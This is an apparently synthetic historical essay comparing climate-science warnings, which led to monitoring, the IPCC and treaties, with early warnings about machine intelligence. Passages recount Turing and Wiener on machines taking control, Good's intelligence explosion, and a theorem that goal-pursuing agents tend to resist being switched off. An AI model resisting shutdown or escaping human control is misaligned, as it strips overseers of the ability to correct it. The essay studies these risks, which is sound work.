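# Why climate warnings built institutions while machine-intelligence warnings did not

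## Two sets of warnings and what came of them

Since the middle of the twentieth century, scientists have issued two public warnings that something people are doing now may cause serious harm decades later. One is that carbon dioxide from burning coal, oil and gas warms the planet. The other is that machines able to out-think people may escape human control or act against human interests. Both warnings took shape between about 1950 and 1965 and came from well-known, well-placed people, but governments treated them very differently.

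The gap was clearest in 1988, when two United Nations agencies founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a standing body of member states that reviews what scientists know about the climate. That December, on Malta's initiative, the General Assembly recognised climate change as "a common concern of mankind", as the United Nations records in its legal history of the climate treaty. Governments also paid for research on artificial intelligence (AI), but no official body existed to study whether people could control the results. The evidence for that absence is indirect. When Britain opened its AI Safety Institute in 2023, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* presented it as the first state-backed organisation devoted to the safety of advanced AI, and the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) also calls it the first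 in the world. Both statements would be false if such a body had existed in 1988.

Warnings about machine intelligence continued, so a lack of them does not explain why no institutions followed. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline of early arguments about dangerous AI, lists one from 1988 itself, in which the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that intelligent machines "threaten our existence" and then argued for building them anyway.

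### What Turing and Wiener warned of

Alan Turing, the British mathematician whose work underlies the modern computer, gave two radio talks on machine intelligence in 1951. In the one broadcast by the BBC on 15 May, he argued that a digital computer can imitate any other calculating machine, so if the brain is a sort of machine, a suitably programmed computer could behave like a brain. It might then think better than we do. Even if people kept such machines under control by "turning off the power at strategic moments", he said, humans would feel humbled as a species. In the other talk he went further, saying that thinking machines would not die, could sharpen their wits on one another, and would before long "outstrip our feeble powers". At some stage, he said, "we should have to expect the machines to take control".

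How seriously Turing meant this is disputed. *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence* (Oxford University Press, 2018) argues that he was making fun of people who feared the new machines, citing his nod to Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* and his remark that the pig or the rat might supersede us too. His tone is dry, but the essay quotes him as calling the prospect "remote" and omits the rest of the sentence, in which he said that it was "not astronomically remote" and could reasonably cause anxiety. He also said that this danger was much closer than the one from pigs and rats. These qualifications suggest that he meant it as a warning, though he expected people to laugh.

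Turing's predicted dates were imprecise and varied. He thought machines might overtake people within a thousand years. In the May talk he expected that by the end of the century it would be very hard to tell a machine's typed answers from a man's. A year later he estimated that no machine would pass his test for at least a hundred years.

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), gave the fuller argument. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) argued against the belief that a machine can produce only what people put into it, and that people can therefore always step in and change its course. His counterexample was a checkers program that reviewed past games and changed the weight it gave to each feature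 of the board. Its tactics surprised the people who played it, and after 10 to 20 hours of learning it could beat the person who had programmed it.

Wiener drew two dangers from this, the first of which was speed. He granted that people can probably understand any machine they build eventually, but perhaps only after it has finished the job, just as a driver may see a wall too late to stop. An off switch does not solve this, because the operator must know that something is going wrong, and with a fast enough machine, Wiener wrote, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off." He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because he cannot sense where his limbs are.

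The other danger was that the goal people gave a machine might differ from the one they had in mind. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt because he cannot sell all the bottles it makes. His graver case was a machine that decides when to fire nuclear weapons. Nobody can train it on real nuclear wars, so it must learn from war games, and if the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win by those rules in a war that destroys the country. The two dangers are worse together, because people can correct a badly stated goal only if they have time to notice it. Where they have no time, Wiener concluded, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

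This is recognisably the worry that AI safety researchers have today, and it appeared in one of the most widely read scientific journals in the world. But Wiener did not say how capable a machine must be before the trouble starts, or when to expect one. He reported that friends expected master-level chess within 10 to 25 years, and declined to guess himself. He asked readers to use their imagination, but did not ask anyone to set up an organisation. The statistician I. J. Good did. He had argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion", and in 1970, according to lukeprog, he wrote that "an association for considering it should be started" and hoped for a thorough discussion of safeguards by 1980.

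People heard the warning about intelligent machines, but few believed it. Some of the venues were small, and Jones (2004), in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*, puts the usual audience for a programme on the BBC's highbrow Third Programme, which carried Turing's May talk, at around 90,000. But he also counts 24 BBC broadcasts on computers and related subjects between 1946 and 1956, and newspapers were already telling readers that "the controlled monster" would become "the monster in control". Douglas Hartree, the Cambridge professor who opened the series in which Turing spoke, assured listeners that a computer carries out its instructions blindly and without thinking. The only review of Turing's talk that Jones could find was by a critic who considered the idea of a thinking machine a misuse of words and said it did not frighten him.

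### The climate warning

The physics behind the climate warning is older. Sunlight passes fairly freely through the air and heats the ground, which gives off infrared radiation that water vapour and carbon dioxide absorb. The air sends part of that heat back down, keeping the surface warmer than it would be without an atmosphere. This is the greenhouse effect. Extra carbon dioxide warms the planet even where the lower air already absorbs nearly all the infrared it can, because the Earth loses its heat to space from thin layers high up. More carbon dioxide raises the height from which heat can escape. The air there is colder and radiates less, so the planet takes in more energy than it gives off and warms until the two balance again. Warmer air also holds more water vapour, which traps more heat.

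Experts were wrong about the upper layers of the atmosphere for half a century. Svante Arrhenius, a Swedish scientist, calculated in 1896 how much a change in carbon dioxide would alter the temperature, and the English engineer Guy Callendar argued in 1938 that the gas was already building up and warming the Earth. Neither was giving a warning in the sense used here, since both thought a warmer world would be rather pleasant. Most of their colleagues thought they were wrong. AIP's *The Carbon Dioxide Greenhouse Effect* (2026), part of a history of climate science from the American Institute of Physics, quotes an American Meteorological Society compendium, published in 1951, the year of Turing's talks, as saying that the field had "abandoned" the idea.

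In 1951 an official looking for a distant danger to take up had no obvious reason to choose carbon dioxide over computers. If anything, computers got better press coverage. That changed on the climate side within a decade. Physicists redid the calculation, and in 1957 Roger Revelle and Hans Suess described the burning of fossil fuels as a vast geophysical experiment. The following year Charles David Keeling began measuring carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa in Hawaii.

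### Four grades of institution

"Institution" here means a standing body or programme that has a mandate and a budget and outlasts the people who gave the warning. These bodies differ greatly in what they can do, so we can sort them into four grades.

- A **monitoring programme** measures the thing that people are worried about, year after year.
- An **assessment body** reviews what experts know and writes it up for people who must decide.
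- A **negotiating forum** brings states together to agree on commitments.
- A **regulator** sets binding rules and can penalise those who break them.

Keeling's measurements clearly belong to the lowest grade. His first reading, on 29 March 1958, was 313 parts per million; the figure for May 2026 was 432, according to UC San Diego's *Annual Carbon Dioxide Peak Reaches 432 Parts per Million* (2026). His son now directs the programme, and a US government agency has kept a separate record since 1974. The IPCC is an assessment body with no power over anyone's emissions, but its first report prompted the next step. The General Assembly took up the findings in 1990 and decided to open treaty talks, according to the IPCC's *Timeline* (2023).

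The top grade is harder to assign. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets for 37 developed countries (Ghosh, 2026, *A history of the United Nations climate change conferences*), but no world authority can force a state to cut its emissions. Only countries and blocs have regulators that can impose real penalties. The European Union, for instance, has capped emissions from power stations and heavy industry since 2005.

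| Year | Climate | Machine intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 1951 | Meteorologists regard the carbon dioxide theory as dead | Turing's two talks |
| 1958 | **Monitoring programme:** Keeling starts at Mauna Loa | None |
| 1960 | Monitoring continues | Wiener's article in *Science* |
| 1970 | Monitoring continues | Good asks for an association; no official body follows |
| 1988 | **Assessment body:** the IPCC | None |
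| 1990–91 | **Negotiating forum:** the General Assembly creates a negotiating committee, which first meets in February 1991 | None |
| 1992–95 | States adopt the climate convention (1992); it enters into force (1994); its members first meet (1995) | None |
| 2005 | **Regulator** (regional): the EU's cap on emissions | None |
| 2018 | All four grades in place | France and Canada propose an international panel on AI |
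| 2023 | | **Monitoring programme** (national): Britain's AI Safety Institute begins testing advanced models |
| 2024 | | **Regulator** (regional): the EU's AI Act enters into force |
| 2025 | | **Assessment body:** the General Assembly creates a scientific panel on AI |
| 2026 | | States hold a Global Dialogue on AI in Geneva; still no negotiating forum |

Some of the entries on the right are generous. Testing a succession of different models is less precise than measuring one gas. Most of the AI Act deals with matters other than machines escaping control, though its rules for the most capable general-purpose models do cover that risk. The 40 members of the UN panel serve as individuals, whereas the IPCC's members are states. Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* describes the Global Dialogue's mandate as discussing cooperation and sharing good practice, and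 no treaty is under negotiation there.

Even so, the contrast holds only from about 1950 to 2017, when climate warnings led to all four grades of institution and machine-intelligence warnings led to none. It weakens quickly from 2018. Climate took thirty years to go from monitoring to a standing assessment body, while AI took about two and gained a regulator in that time.

### The explanation to test

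One explanation for those seven decades runs as follows.

1. Officials act on a distant risk only if non-experts find it credible.
2. Four things supply that credibility: a calculable mechanism, a measured trend, a sponsoring discipline and official assessments.
3. Climate had all four.
4. Machine intelligence had none.

A calculable mechanism is a causal chain whose steps have units and follow known laws, so a given input produces a numerical output with an error range. Burning tons of coal adds parts per million of carbon dioxide, which lead to degrees of warming. Wiener's argument also has steps, but no one could put a number into it. A measured trend is a series of readings, like Keeling's, of one defined quantity, taken by a fixed method over years. A sponsoring discipline is an established profession that treats the risk as part of its subject and provides the posts, journals and data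 for studying it. An official assessment is an expert review that a government or its scientific academy has requested and endorses.

The argument explains the failure of the machine-intelligence warnings better than the success of the climate warnings. If officials act only on risks that non-experts find credible, and machine intelligence lacked all four of the listed sources of credibility, then the decades of silence follow. This holds only if nothing else could have made the risk credible, and a frightening accident or a famous advocate might have. For climate, the premises make credibility necessary for government action but not sufficient, so they don't explain why governments acted in 1988 rather than 1968, or why they acted at all.

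The premise is also somewhat circular. An official assessment is itself a sign of government interest, which is close to what needs explaining. The premise holds only if one-off reports came before the standing body and helped create it.

A simpler possible explanation is that officials ignored warnings about thinking machines because no such machines existed, whereas carbon dioxide was rising while Keeling measured it. If so, officials were sensibly giving less attention to a distant danger, and credibility had little to do with it. Two histories are not enough to decide between these explanations, because the climate warnings had all four supports and also concerned a harmful process that had already begun. Nor are they enough to determine which of the four supports mattered most. That requires comparing other long-range warnings, such as those about ozone, asteroids, nuclear winter and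 nanotechnology, which had some of the supports but lacked others.

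## Mechanisms that can be calculated and machines that do not yet exist

The calculable mechanism is the first of the four supports to examine, because rising carbon dioxide worries only people who know what the gas does. The climate calculation has three steps: from tons of fuel to parts per million (ppm) of carbon dioxide, from that concentration to watts of trapped heat per square metre, and from watts to degrees of warming. Anyone who doubts one step can test it separately, for instance by sending infrared radiation through a tube of gas.

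The argument about intelligent machines concerned something nobody had built, so there was nothing to experiment on. Engineers can still calculate whether an unbuilt bridge will stand, because they know how strong steel is and how loads add up, but in the 1960s nobody knew anything comparable about thinking machines.

### How many degrees for a doubling

Arrhenius began by trying to explain the ice ages. In *On the Influence of Carbonic Acid in the Air upon the Temperature of the Ground* (1896), he wrote that he would never have undertaken "these tedious calculations" without the lively debates at the Stockholm Physics Society over what had caused them. He needed to know how strongly carbon dioxide and water vapour absorb heat, which no laboratory could measure, so he used an American astronomer's measurements of heat from the Moon. The Moon's rays cross more air when it is low than when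 it is high, and the difference in heat shows how much the gases absorb. He then calculated the temperature change by latitude and season, allowing for the extra water vapour that warmer air holds. Crawford (1997), in *Arrhenius' 1896 Model of the Greenhouse Effect in Context*, reports estimates of between 10,000 and 100,000 separate calculations.

Arrhenius calculated that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the ground by 5 to 6°C, a figure he lowered to 4°C in his popular book *Worlds in the Making* (1908). He also found that each time carbon dioxide is multiplied by the same factor, the temperature rises by nearly the same amount, a rule that still holds. In his calculations, multiplying the gas by 1.5 warmed the ground by about 3.4°C, and multiplying it by about 1.5 again produced the same further warming.

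The data barely supported this. They covered two-thirds to one and a half times the existing amount of gas, so the figure for a doubling was an extrapolation, as Crawford notes. Weart (1997), in *The Discovery of the Risk of Global Warming*, calls the calculations almost worthless but grants that they showed the effect might be large enough to matter.

The objection that discredited Arrhenius's theory also rested on a measurement. The Swedish physicist Knut Ångström had an assistant, Herr Koch, send infrared through a tube holding somewhat less carbon dioxide than a column of air as tall as the atmosphere. When Koch cut the gas by a third, almost the same amount of radiation got through. This suggested that a little of the gas already blocks all the radiation it can, so adding more should make no difference. Water vapour also seemed to absorb in the same bands. Koch was too confident in his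 instruments. He reported a change of at most 0.4%, while AIP gives the true figure as about 1%. The worse mistake was to treat the atmosphere as one slab and ignore the thin upper layers from which heat escapes. Arrhenius made roughly these points in reply, but hardly anyone noticed.

Callendar, an expert on steam technology, put figures on his claim that the warming had already begun. In *The artificial production of carbon dioxide and its influence on temperature*, Callendar (1938) estimated that people had added about 150 billion tons of carbon dioxide to the air in half a century, that three-quarters of it had stayed there, and that it was warming the Earth by 0.003°C a year. He also estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by 2°C. Nautilus' *The Part-Time Climate Scientist* quotes his opening remark that few scientists would admit that people could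 influence "phenomena of so vast a scale", and Sir George Simpson, a prominent meteorologist, dismissed the link between the gas and the temperature as "rather a coincidence".

Some of the criticism was sound. Callendar had calculated how radiation moves heat through the air but ignored convection, the rising of warm air, which also moves much of the heat. More moisture might also mean more clouds, which reflect sunlight. Archer and Pierrehumbert (2011), in *The Sky is Rising!*, add that his calculation was a step backward from Arrhenius's in leaving out the extra water vapour. They also think he was wrong to see human influence in the temperature record, where it did not stand out from natural variation until the 1970s.

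Unlike Callendar, the physicist Gilbert Plass had a digital computer and accurate laboratory measurements of how carbon dioxide absorbs infrared. In *The Carbon Dioxide Theory of Climatic Change*, Plass (1956) calculated the upward and downward radiation at every kilometre from the ground to 75 km for three concentrations of the gas. The calculated warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide was 3.6°C under clear skies and 2.5°C with average cloud.

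He also answered the water-vapour objection with numbers. Water vapour thins out quickly with height while carbon dioxide does not, so even a short way above the ground carbon dioxide controls the radiation in its part of the spectrum. A good spectrometer also shows that the two gases' seemingly smeared absorption bands are made of separate thin lines, which fall at random relative to one another and leave gaps. Allowing for the overlap lowered his result by 20% at most.

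To turn radiation into temperature, Plass assumed that each degree of warming sends about 2.3 more watts per square metre, in modern units, from the surface to space. He acknowledged that he could not calculate this number, the weakest in his argument, accurately until someone studied the water-vapour spectrum in detail. When a better value arrived, he said, readers should multiply all his temperatures by the ratio of the new value to the old. His critics still had a case, since he assumed that nothing else, including clouds and the amount of water vapour, would change as the Earth warmed. One authority thought it almost certain that his figures would need "many strong revisions".

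In 1967, Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald, working at a US government laboratory, made the most important revision. They modelled a single column of air, let convection carry heat upward, and kept the relative humidity constant, so that warmer air held more water vapour. Doubling carbon dioxide warmed the surface by about 2.4°C, compared with 1.3°C when the amount of water vapour was held fixed. The added water vapour, which Callendar and Plass had left out, therefore accounted for nearly half of the warming. The model had no geography or ocean currents, and its clouds did not change as the air warmed. Clouds remained the hardest part to model, and they are a large reason why a US National Academy panel in 1979 gave a range of 1.5 to 4.5°C instead of a single number.

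### Why the sea does not take it all

All of this mattered only if the gas stayed in the air, and most scientists thought it would not. The oceans hold about 50 times as much carbon dioxide as the atmosphere. According to a standard work of 1924, the sea absorbed 95% of whatever carbon dioxide entered the air.

Revelle, who directed the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California, and Suess, a chemist he had hired, set out to measure how much carbon dioxide the sea was taking up. They used carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon that is present in living things but has decayed away in coal and oil. Published estimates of how long a molecule of carbon dioxide stays in the air before entering the sea ranged from 16 hours to about 1,000 years. Revelle and Suess (1957) estimated about ten years in *Carbon dioxide exchange between atmosphere and ocean and the question of an increase of atmospheric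 CO2 during the past decades*. The oceans as a whole seemed to turn over in several hundred years. Both rates looked fast enough to carry the surplus gas into the depths, and they concluded in their draft that the sea had absorbed most of the carbon dioxide released since the industrial revolution.

Revelle then realized that he had answered the wrong question. A typical molecule of carbon dioxide enters the sea within ten years, but it may come out again.

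1. Very little of the carbon in seawater is dissolved gas. About nine-tenths is bicarbonate, and most of the rest is carbonate.
2. When carbon dioxide dissolves, most of it reacts with carbonate to make more bicarbonate, and this makes room for more gas.
3. Carbonate is scarce, so the reaction soon uses up an appreciable share of it, and the water becomes more acidic.
4. More of the newly arrived carbon then stays as dissolved gas, which escapes back into the air.

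The ocean's surface water comes into balance with the air after absorbing about a tenth of the carbon dioxide that a simple calculation predicts. If carbon dioxide in the air rises by 10%, the total carbon dissolved in the surface water rises by only about 1%. The deep ocean could absorb far more, but carbon moves down to it slowly through the surface water.

Chemists had published the necessary data in the 1930s, but nobody had done this calculation, because those who studied carbon dioxide in the sea wanted to explain the ice ages and had asked how uptake changes with temperature. Even Revelle seems to have grasped the point late. The paragraph that contains it nearly contradicts the rest of the paper, and Weart found that paragraph attached with Scotch tape to the draft in the Scripps archives.

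The paper's forecast was mild because Revelle assumed that industry would keep emitting at the same rate. He calculated that carbon dioxide would level off after a few centuries, at most 40% higher. But he had reason to expect emissions to grow. Time's *Science: One Big Greenhouse* (1956), an article about his work that appeared three months before he and Suess submitted the paper, projected that emissions would rise from 9 billion tons a year in 1950 to 47 billion in 2010. Before publication, he added that the build-up might become significant within decades if fuel use kept growing exponentially. Fuel use did keep growing, and the air now holds about 50% more carbon dioxide than before the industrial revolution.

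In 1959 two meteorologists in Stockholm, Bert Bolin and Erik Eriksson, combined Revelle's chemistry with exponentially growing emissions. They explained the ocean's buffer clearly and used a model in which only the top 2% of the ocean mixes quickly with the air. They calculated that carbon dioxide in the air would rise 25% by 2000, a level it reached in 2010. Because they assumed growing emissions, the rise they predicted would come within the lifetimes of people already alive.

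In *Roger Revelle's Discovery* (American Institute of Physics, 2021), Weart retells the story of the 1957 paper at length. He judges that its sentence about a large-scale geophysical experiment, which can look like the first climate warning, was not a warning, and that Revelle mainly wanted to show that the subject deserved attention. To Revelle and most of his colleagues, "experiment" was a cheerful word. Weart quotes another historian who thought the paper was "basically a grant proposal". The paper's ending fits that description, since it points out that the coming International Geophysical Year offered a chance to collect the missing data. Revelle got some of the Geophysical Year money and used it to hire Keeling.

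He told *Time* that the climate might suffer a "violent effect" in 50 years or so, but the magazine added that he had "not reached the stage of warning". Ten years later he still thought people's attitude to rising carbon dioxide "should probably contain more curiosity than apprehension".

### The same sum today

Nobody now needs a year of hand calculation or a 1950s computer to get the middle link of the chain. In 1998 Gunnar Myhre and colleagues fitted a short formula to detailed radiation calculations:

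forcing = 5.35 × ln(C/C₀)

Here C₀ is the starting concentration of carbon dioxide, C is the new one, and ln is the natural logarithm. Forcing is the change in the Earth's energy balance. For a doubling, C/C₀ is 2 and its logarithm is 0.693, so the forcing is 3.7 watts per square metre. More recent estimates are nearer 3.9. The logarithm expresses Arrhenius's rule about equal ratios. It arises because the gas already absorbs nearly all the infrared radiation in the middle of its absorption band, so adding more increases absorption mostly at the edges.

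Keeling's carbon dioxide record began at about 315 ppm in 1958, and the average for 2025 was about 427. The ratio is 1.36 and its logarithm is 0.304, which gives 1.6 watts per square metre, or 44% of the forcing from a doubling. If a doubling eventually warms the Earth by 3°C, the carbon dioxide added since 1958 will eventually warm it by about 1.3°C. The 1979 panel's range gives 0.7 to 2.0°C. Other gases and particles that reflect sunlight need their own terms. The uncertainty is wide, but its source is clear, and every value in the range means warming.

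### Good's argument, premise by premise

I. J. Good had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking. His 1965 article, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, has the form of a proof.

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine, one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Good thought this more likely than not before the year 2000.
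2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So the machine can design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines can design better ones still, which makes an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

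The third step follows almost by definition from the first two, but whether the fourth follows depends on how much better each machine is than the one before. If each machine designs a successor 10% better than itself, then after 100 generations the machines are nearly 14,000 times better than the first. If instead the first successor is 10% better and each later gain is half the previous one, the machines never get more than about 21% better than the first, however many generations follow. Both cases satisfy Good's first three steps, but only the first case is an explosion.

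| Term in the argument | What a reader would need in order to compute with it | What a reader had in 1965 |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | One scale for people and machines, so that "far surpass" means an amount | Tests that rank people against one another |
| Better machine | The gain in the next machine for a given gain in its designer | No case of a machine that had designed a better one |
| Explosion | The time each generation takes | The speed of computers, which says little about how long design takes |
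| Docile | A measure of obedience, and how it changes as machines improve | Nothing |

Good discussed the number of neurons in the cortex and proposed a theory of how groups of them might produce thought. But he had no law relating the number of components to the amount of intelligence, so readers could not calculate intelligence from his neuron figures as Plass had calculated warming from spectral lines. Neither sceptics nor believers had an experiment that could test the fourth step.

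### Later attempts to supply the numbers

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers made the argument more precise in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*. He identified the assumption on which the fourth step depends, that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, and called it the proportionality thesis. Readers could now see exactly which assumption to dispute, but there were still no units for measuring intelligence or design ability.

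Economists have come closer by replacing intelligence with something they can count. They usually choose the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work a fixed stock of computers can do. Let *r* be the number of times that efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If AI systems do all the research, better software means more research, and progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes a year. With *r* at 1.2, each later doubling takes about 11% less time than the one before, and efficiency in the equations becomes infinite in just over nine years. With *r* at 0.8, each doubling takes 19% longer than the last. No real system can become infinitely efficient, so modellers add a ceiling, but they have to guess where it is.

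Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden used such a model in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), written for the research organisation Forethought. Their central value for *r* was 1.2, in a range from 0.4 to 3.6. This is an advance on Good, because a reader can disagree with a specific number. But the range includes values both below and above 1, so it leaves open whether there would be an explosion at all, while the uncertainty about climate sensitivity is over how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide brings.

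A second unknown is whether more research is useful without more computers to run the experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to settle this with data from four AI companies, but the result depended on how they set up the estimate. In one version, researchers could readily substitute for computing power, which favours an intelligence explosion. In the other, which accounted for the growing size of the experiments, researchers could not substitute for it at all.

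The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti reached a much less dramatic result in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), which fits a model of the whole economy to the history of automation in the United States. In the model, machines gradually take over the production of both goods and ideas, and growth speeds up. But the tasks that people still do limit how much total output can rise, so output is only 4% higher in 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and only 19% higher in 2060. This result depends heavily on how fast machines take over those last tasks, and the past may be a poor guide to that pace.

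All these models treat ability as a single quantity, and Davidson and Houlden assume Good's first premise at the outset. They also leave out his last premise, so a model can show software improving a thousandfold but not whether people can still control it. The closest thing to a calculation about control is a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021. In certain simple mathematical environments, most goals make it best for an agent to keep its options open, which often means not letting anyone switch it off. The theorem applies to agents that pursue their goals perfectly, and it doesn't give the probability that a particular trained system will behave this way.

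### Numbers without alarm

Being able to calculate the warming was not enough to alarm people. Arrhenius had a figure for it and knew that burning coal was adding carbon dioxide to the air, but he looked forward to the result. In an 1896 lecture that Crawford quotes, he said that his listeners' descendants would live "under a warmer sky", and in *Worlds in the Making* he hoped for "more equable and better climates" and bigger harvests. Callendar did not mind the prospect either. Plass wrote of a serious problem for future generations, but he put it several centuries off and was mainly interested in the ice ages. For 60 years, the people who had calculated the warming were mostly not worried by it, and governments founded no institutions to address it.

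I. J. Good's article opens by declaring that the survival of man depends on building an ultraintelligent machine soon. Like Arrhenius, he saw the mechanism and welcomed where it led, though he had no calculation of its effect. Arrhenius did have one and was still optimistic, so it is hard to credit the number with turning a theory into a warning.

Two other things changed in the late 1950s. With emissions growing exponentially, warming was now expected within the lifetime of Bolin and Eriksson's younger readers rather than in a remote century. The public had also become less trusting of industry, which Weart connects with the outcry over nuclear fallout and worries about DDT. He gives an example from 1959, when *Scientific American* published a mild article in which Plass remarked that a few more decades of warming would make a good test of his theory. The editors illustrated it with smoking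 factory chimneys and a caption about man upsetting the balance of nature.

Still, calculability probably helped in a less dramatic way over the long run, because people who were wrong could find out that they were. Critics objected that carbon dioxide's absorption was already saturated, that water vapour absorbed in the same bands, and that the sea would take up the excess gas. These were all good objections, and each rested on a quantity that someone could measure better. When Hartree told BBC listeners that computers only carry out instructions, and Turing told them that a computer might think, no measurement could decide between them, and people could still have the same argument decades later.

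Even this took luck. Being able to calculate the mechanism was of little use until someone with money had a reason to do it, and the better measurements came from people working on infrared for weapons, the dating of ancient remains and the disposal of nuclear waste. Weart thinks the discovery could have come much later if just one of a handful of scientists had been less interested.

It is harder to say whether the lack of numbers held back the warnings about machine intelligence, because the machine was also missing, and either could explain the lack of response. The atomic bomb is a case with numbers but no machine. In March 1940 nobody had built one, but the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that about a kilogram of uranium-235 would be enough. Although their estimate was too low by a factor of dozens, a British government committee was meeting on the subject within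 weeks. Britain was at war and feared that Germany would build a bomb first, so the calculation was not the only reason for the response. But officials were evidently willing to act on a machine that did not exist when someone could tell them roughly how much of which material it would need.

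## The Keeling curve as a continuous measurement

Plass could calculate what a doubling of carbon dioxide would do, but in 1956 nobody could show that the amount in the air was rising. Published readings ranged from under 200 ppm near the North Pole to over 350 ppm near the equator. Keeling recalled two decades later, in *The Influence of Mauna Loa Observatory on the Development of Atmospheric CO2*, that scientists had generally believed the concentration depended on the place and had no clear trend over time.

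A column of rising numbers is easy to dispute. To convince someone who would rather not believe it, a measured trend needs to meet six conditions:

- It tracks one defined quantity, so nobody can object that only the definition has changed.
- The method is fixed and calibrated, so a higher reading ten years later cannot come from a new instrument.
- The baseline is clean, meaning that local disturbances are small beside the change or that observers remove them by a stated rule.
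- There are no long gaps in which the instrument might have drifted.
- The people who cause the change do not control the numbers.
- People know how the quantity leads to harm.

If only the last condition is missing, people may believe the trend completely and still have no reason to care about it.

### Why fifteen stations failed

In 1954 a Stockholm conference on gases needed by crops called for regular measurements of carbon dioxide, partly because the gas might alter the climate. Universities and other institutions then set up 15 stations across Scandinavia. Their readings varied from day to day and between stations. The American Institute of Physics' *Money for Keeling* (2024) notes that a factory, a forest or a flock of sheep could shift them, and quotes one expert who found it "almost hopeless" to get reliable estimates this way.

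The stations all measured the same gas in the same unit, but their method and baseline were flawed. They absorbed carbon dioxide in a chemical solution, which was not accurate enough, and they stood among farms and woods. No one noticed these problems because the readings fit an existing theory. Kurt Buch of Finland, who supervised the network at first, had concluded after years of study that each mass of air had its own concentration, from 150–230 ppm in the high Arctic to 320–370 ppm in the tropics. The similar scatter from the new stations seemed to confirm this, and to prove that cheap chemical methods would always be good enough, since the differences they had to detect were so large.

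Keeling, then a young chemist at the California Institute of Technology, had a more accurate method. He froze the carbon dioxide out of each air sample with liquid nitrogen, then measured it with a manometer, a pressure gauge he had adapted from a 1916 paper. Each sample took more than an hour. In 1955 and 1956 he sampled the air in forests, on beaches and on mountains, and found close to 315 ppm nearly everywhere around midday. The lowest reading in a Yosemite forest was 316.2 ppm, and the reading over barren ground a few miles away was 315.9 ppm.

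Because the CO2 concentration in well-mixed air was the same almost everywhere, scientists could quickly detect a rise of 1 ppm a year with one good station. If it had really varied by 100 ppm or more from place to place, they would have needed a large network and decades of readings.

### From the volcano to the strip chart

Harry Wexler, head of research at the US Weather Bureau, interviewed Keeling for 15 minutes in early 1956 and decided to back continuous measurements at Mauna Loa. The decision was risky because Keeling wanted to use infrared gas analysers built for factories. He had not tested one, and the manufacturer did not claim that they were accurate enough. Most of the scientists planning the International Geophysical Year, the research campaign that would pay for the work, thought such expensive equipment was unnecessary.

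The measurement worked as follows.

1. A pump drew air through the analyser, which measured how much infrared the carbon dioxide in it absorbed, and a pen recorded the result continuously on a paper chart.
2. The operators compared the air with reference gases, prepared mixtures of carbon dioxide in nitrogen.
3. Keeling measured the reference gases with his manometer, so that every reading rested on a pressure he could check.
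4. He discarded readings from disturbed air. About half the Mauna Loa records showed some disturbance from volcanic vents, from burning on the island, or from winds that blew up the slope with air low in carbon dioxide. He kept those from periods when the wind blew downslope or strongly from the side and the concentration held nearly steady for several hours or more.

The rule for discarding readings was based on the wind and the steadiness of the reading, so it did not favour high values over low ones or later years over earlier ones. A sceptic would check this step most closely, because an observer who discards data could remove whatever doesn't fit. Carbon dioxide also rose in air collected in flasks at the South Pole, where there was no volcano nearby.

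The calibration has needed constant work. In the 1970s Charles David Keeling's group had to correct the Mauna Loa readings for an error in how the analysers responded to different gas mixtures. Laboratories can now buy suitable analysers off the shelf, but Morgan and Ralph Keeling (Charles David Keeling's son) explain in *How the dismantling of NOAA threatens the Keeling Curve* (2025) that each one still needs tanks of air with a known carbon dioxide content to distinguish 427.6 ppm from 427.7. They say probably fewer than 30 people worldwide make these sustained measurements.

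Revelle wanted Keeling to deal with ships and aircraft first and would not sign his travel orders, so Wexler sent another man to install the analyser at Mauna Loa in March 1958. The first day's reading was within 1 ppm of what Keeling had predicted, a match he later called an accident. The carbon dioxide concentration rose for two months, and then the power failed. When readings resumed in July, they were below the March value, and Keeling worried that the results would be hopelessly erratic. But the concentration climbed month after month from November, and the same pattern repeated the next year, because plants were taking up carbon dioxide in summer and releasing it in winter.

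### What the 1960 paper found

*The Concentration and Isotopic Abundances of Carbon Dioxide in the Atmosphere* (Keeling, 1960) combined continuous readings from Hawaii, California and Antarctica with flask samples from aircraft, a ship, Arctic ice floes and the South Pole. Keeling found a yearly cycle in carbon dioxide everywhere he measured in the northern hemisphere, with a larger swing and an earlier minimum farther north. He found none in the southern hemisphere, which has less plant-covered land outside the tropics. The mix of carbon isotopes in the air changed over the year as it would if land plants caused the cycle, but he called this conclusion tentative because he had few isotope measurements.

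He also found that carbon dioxide was rising. Wherever he had more than a year of data, the second year's average was higher than the first. The longest record came from the South Pole, not Mauna Loa, where the increase was about 1.3 ppm a year. Over the northern Pacific it appeared to be between 0.5 and 1.2 ppm.

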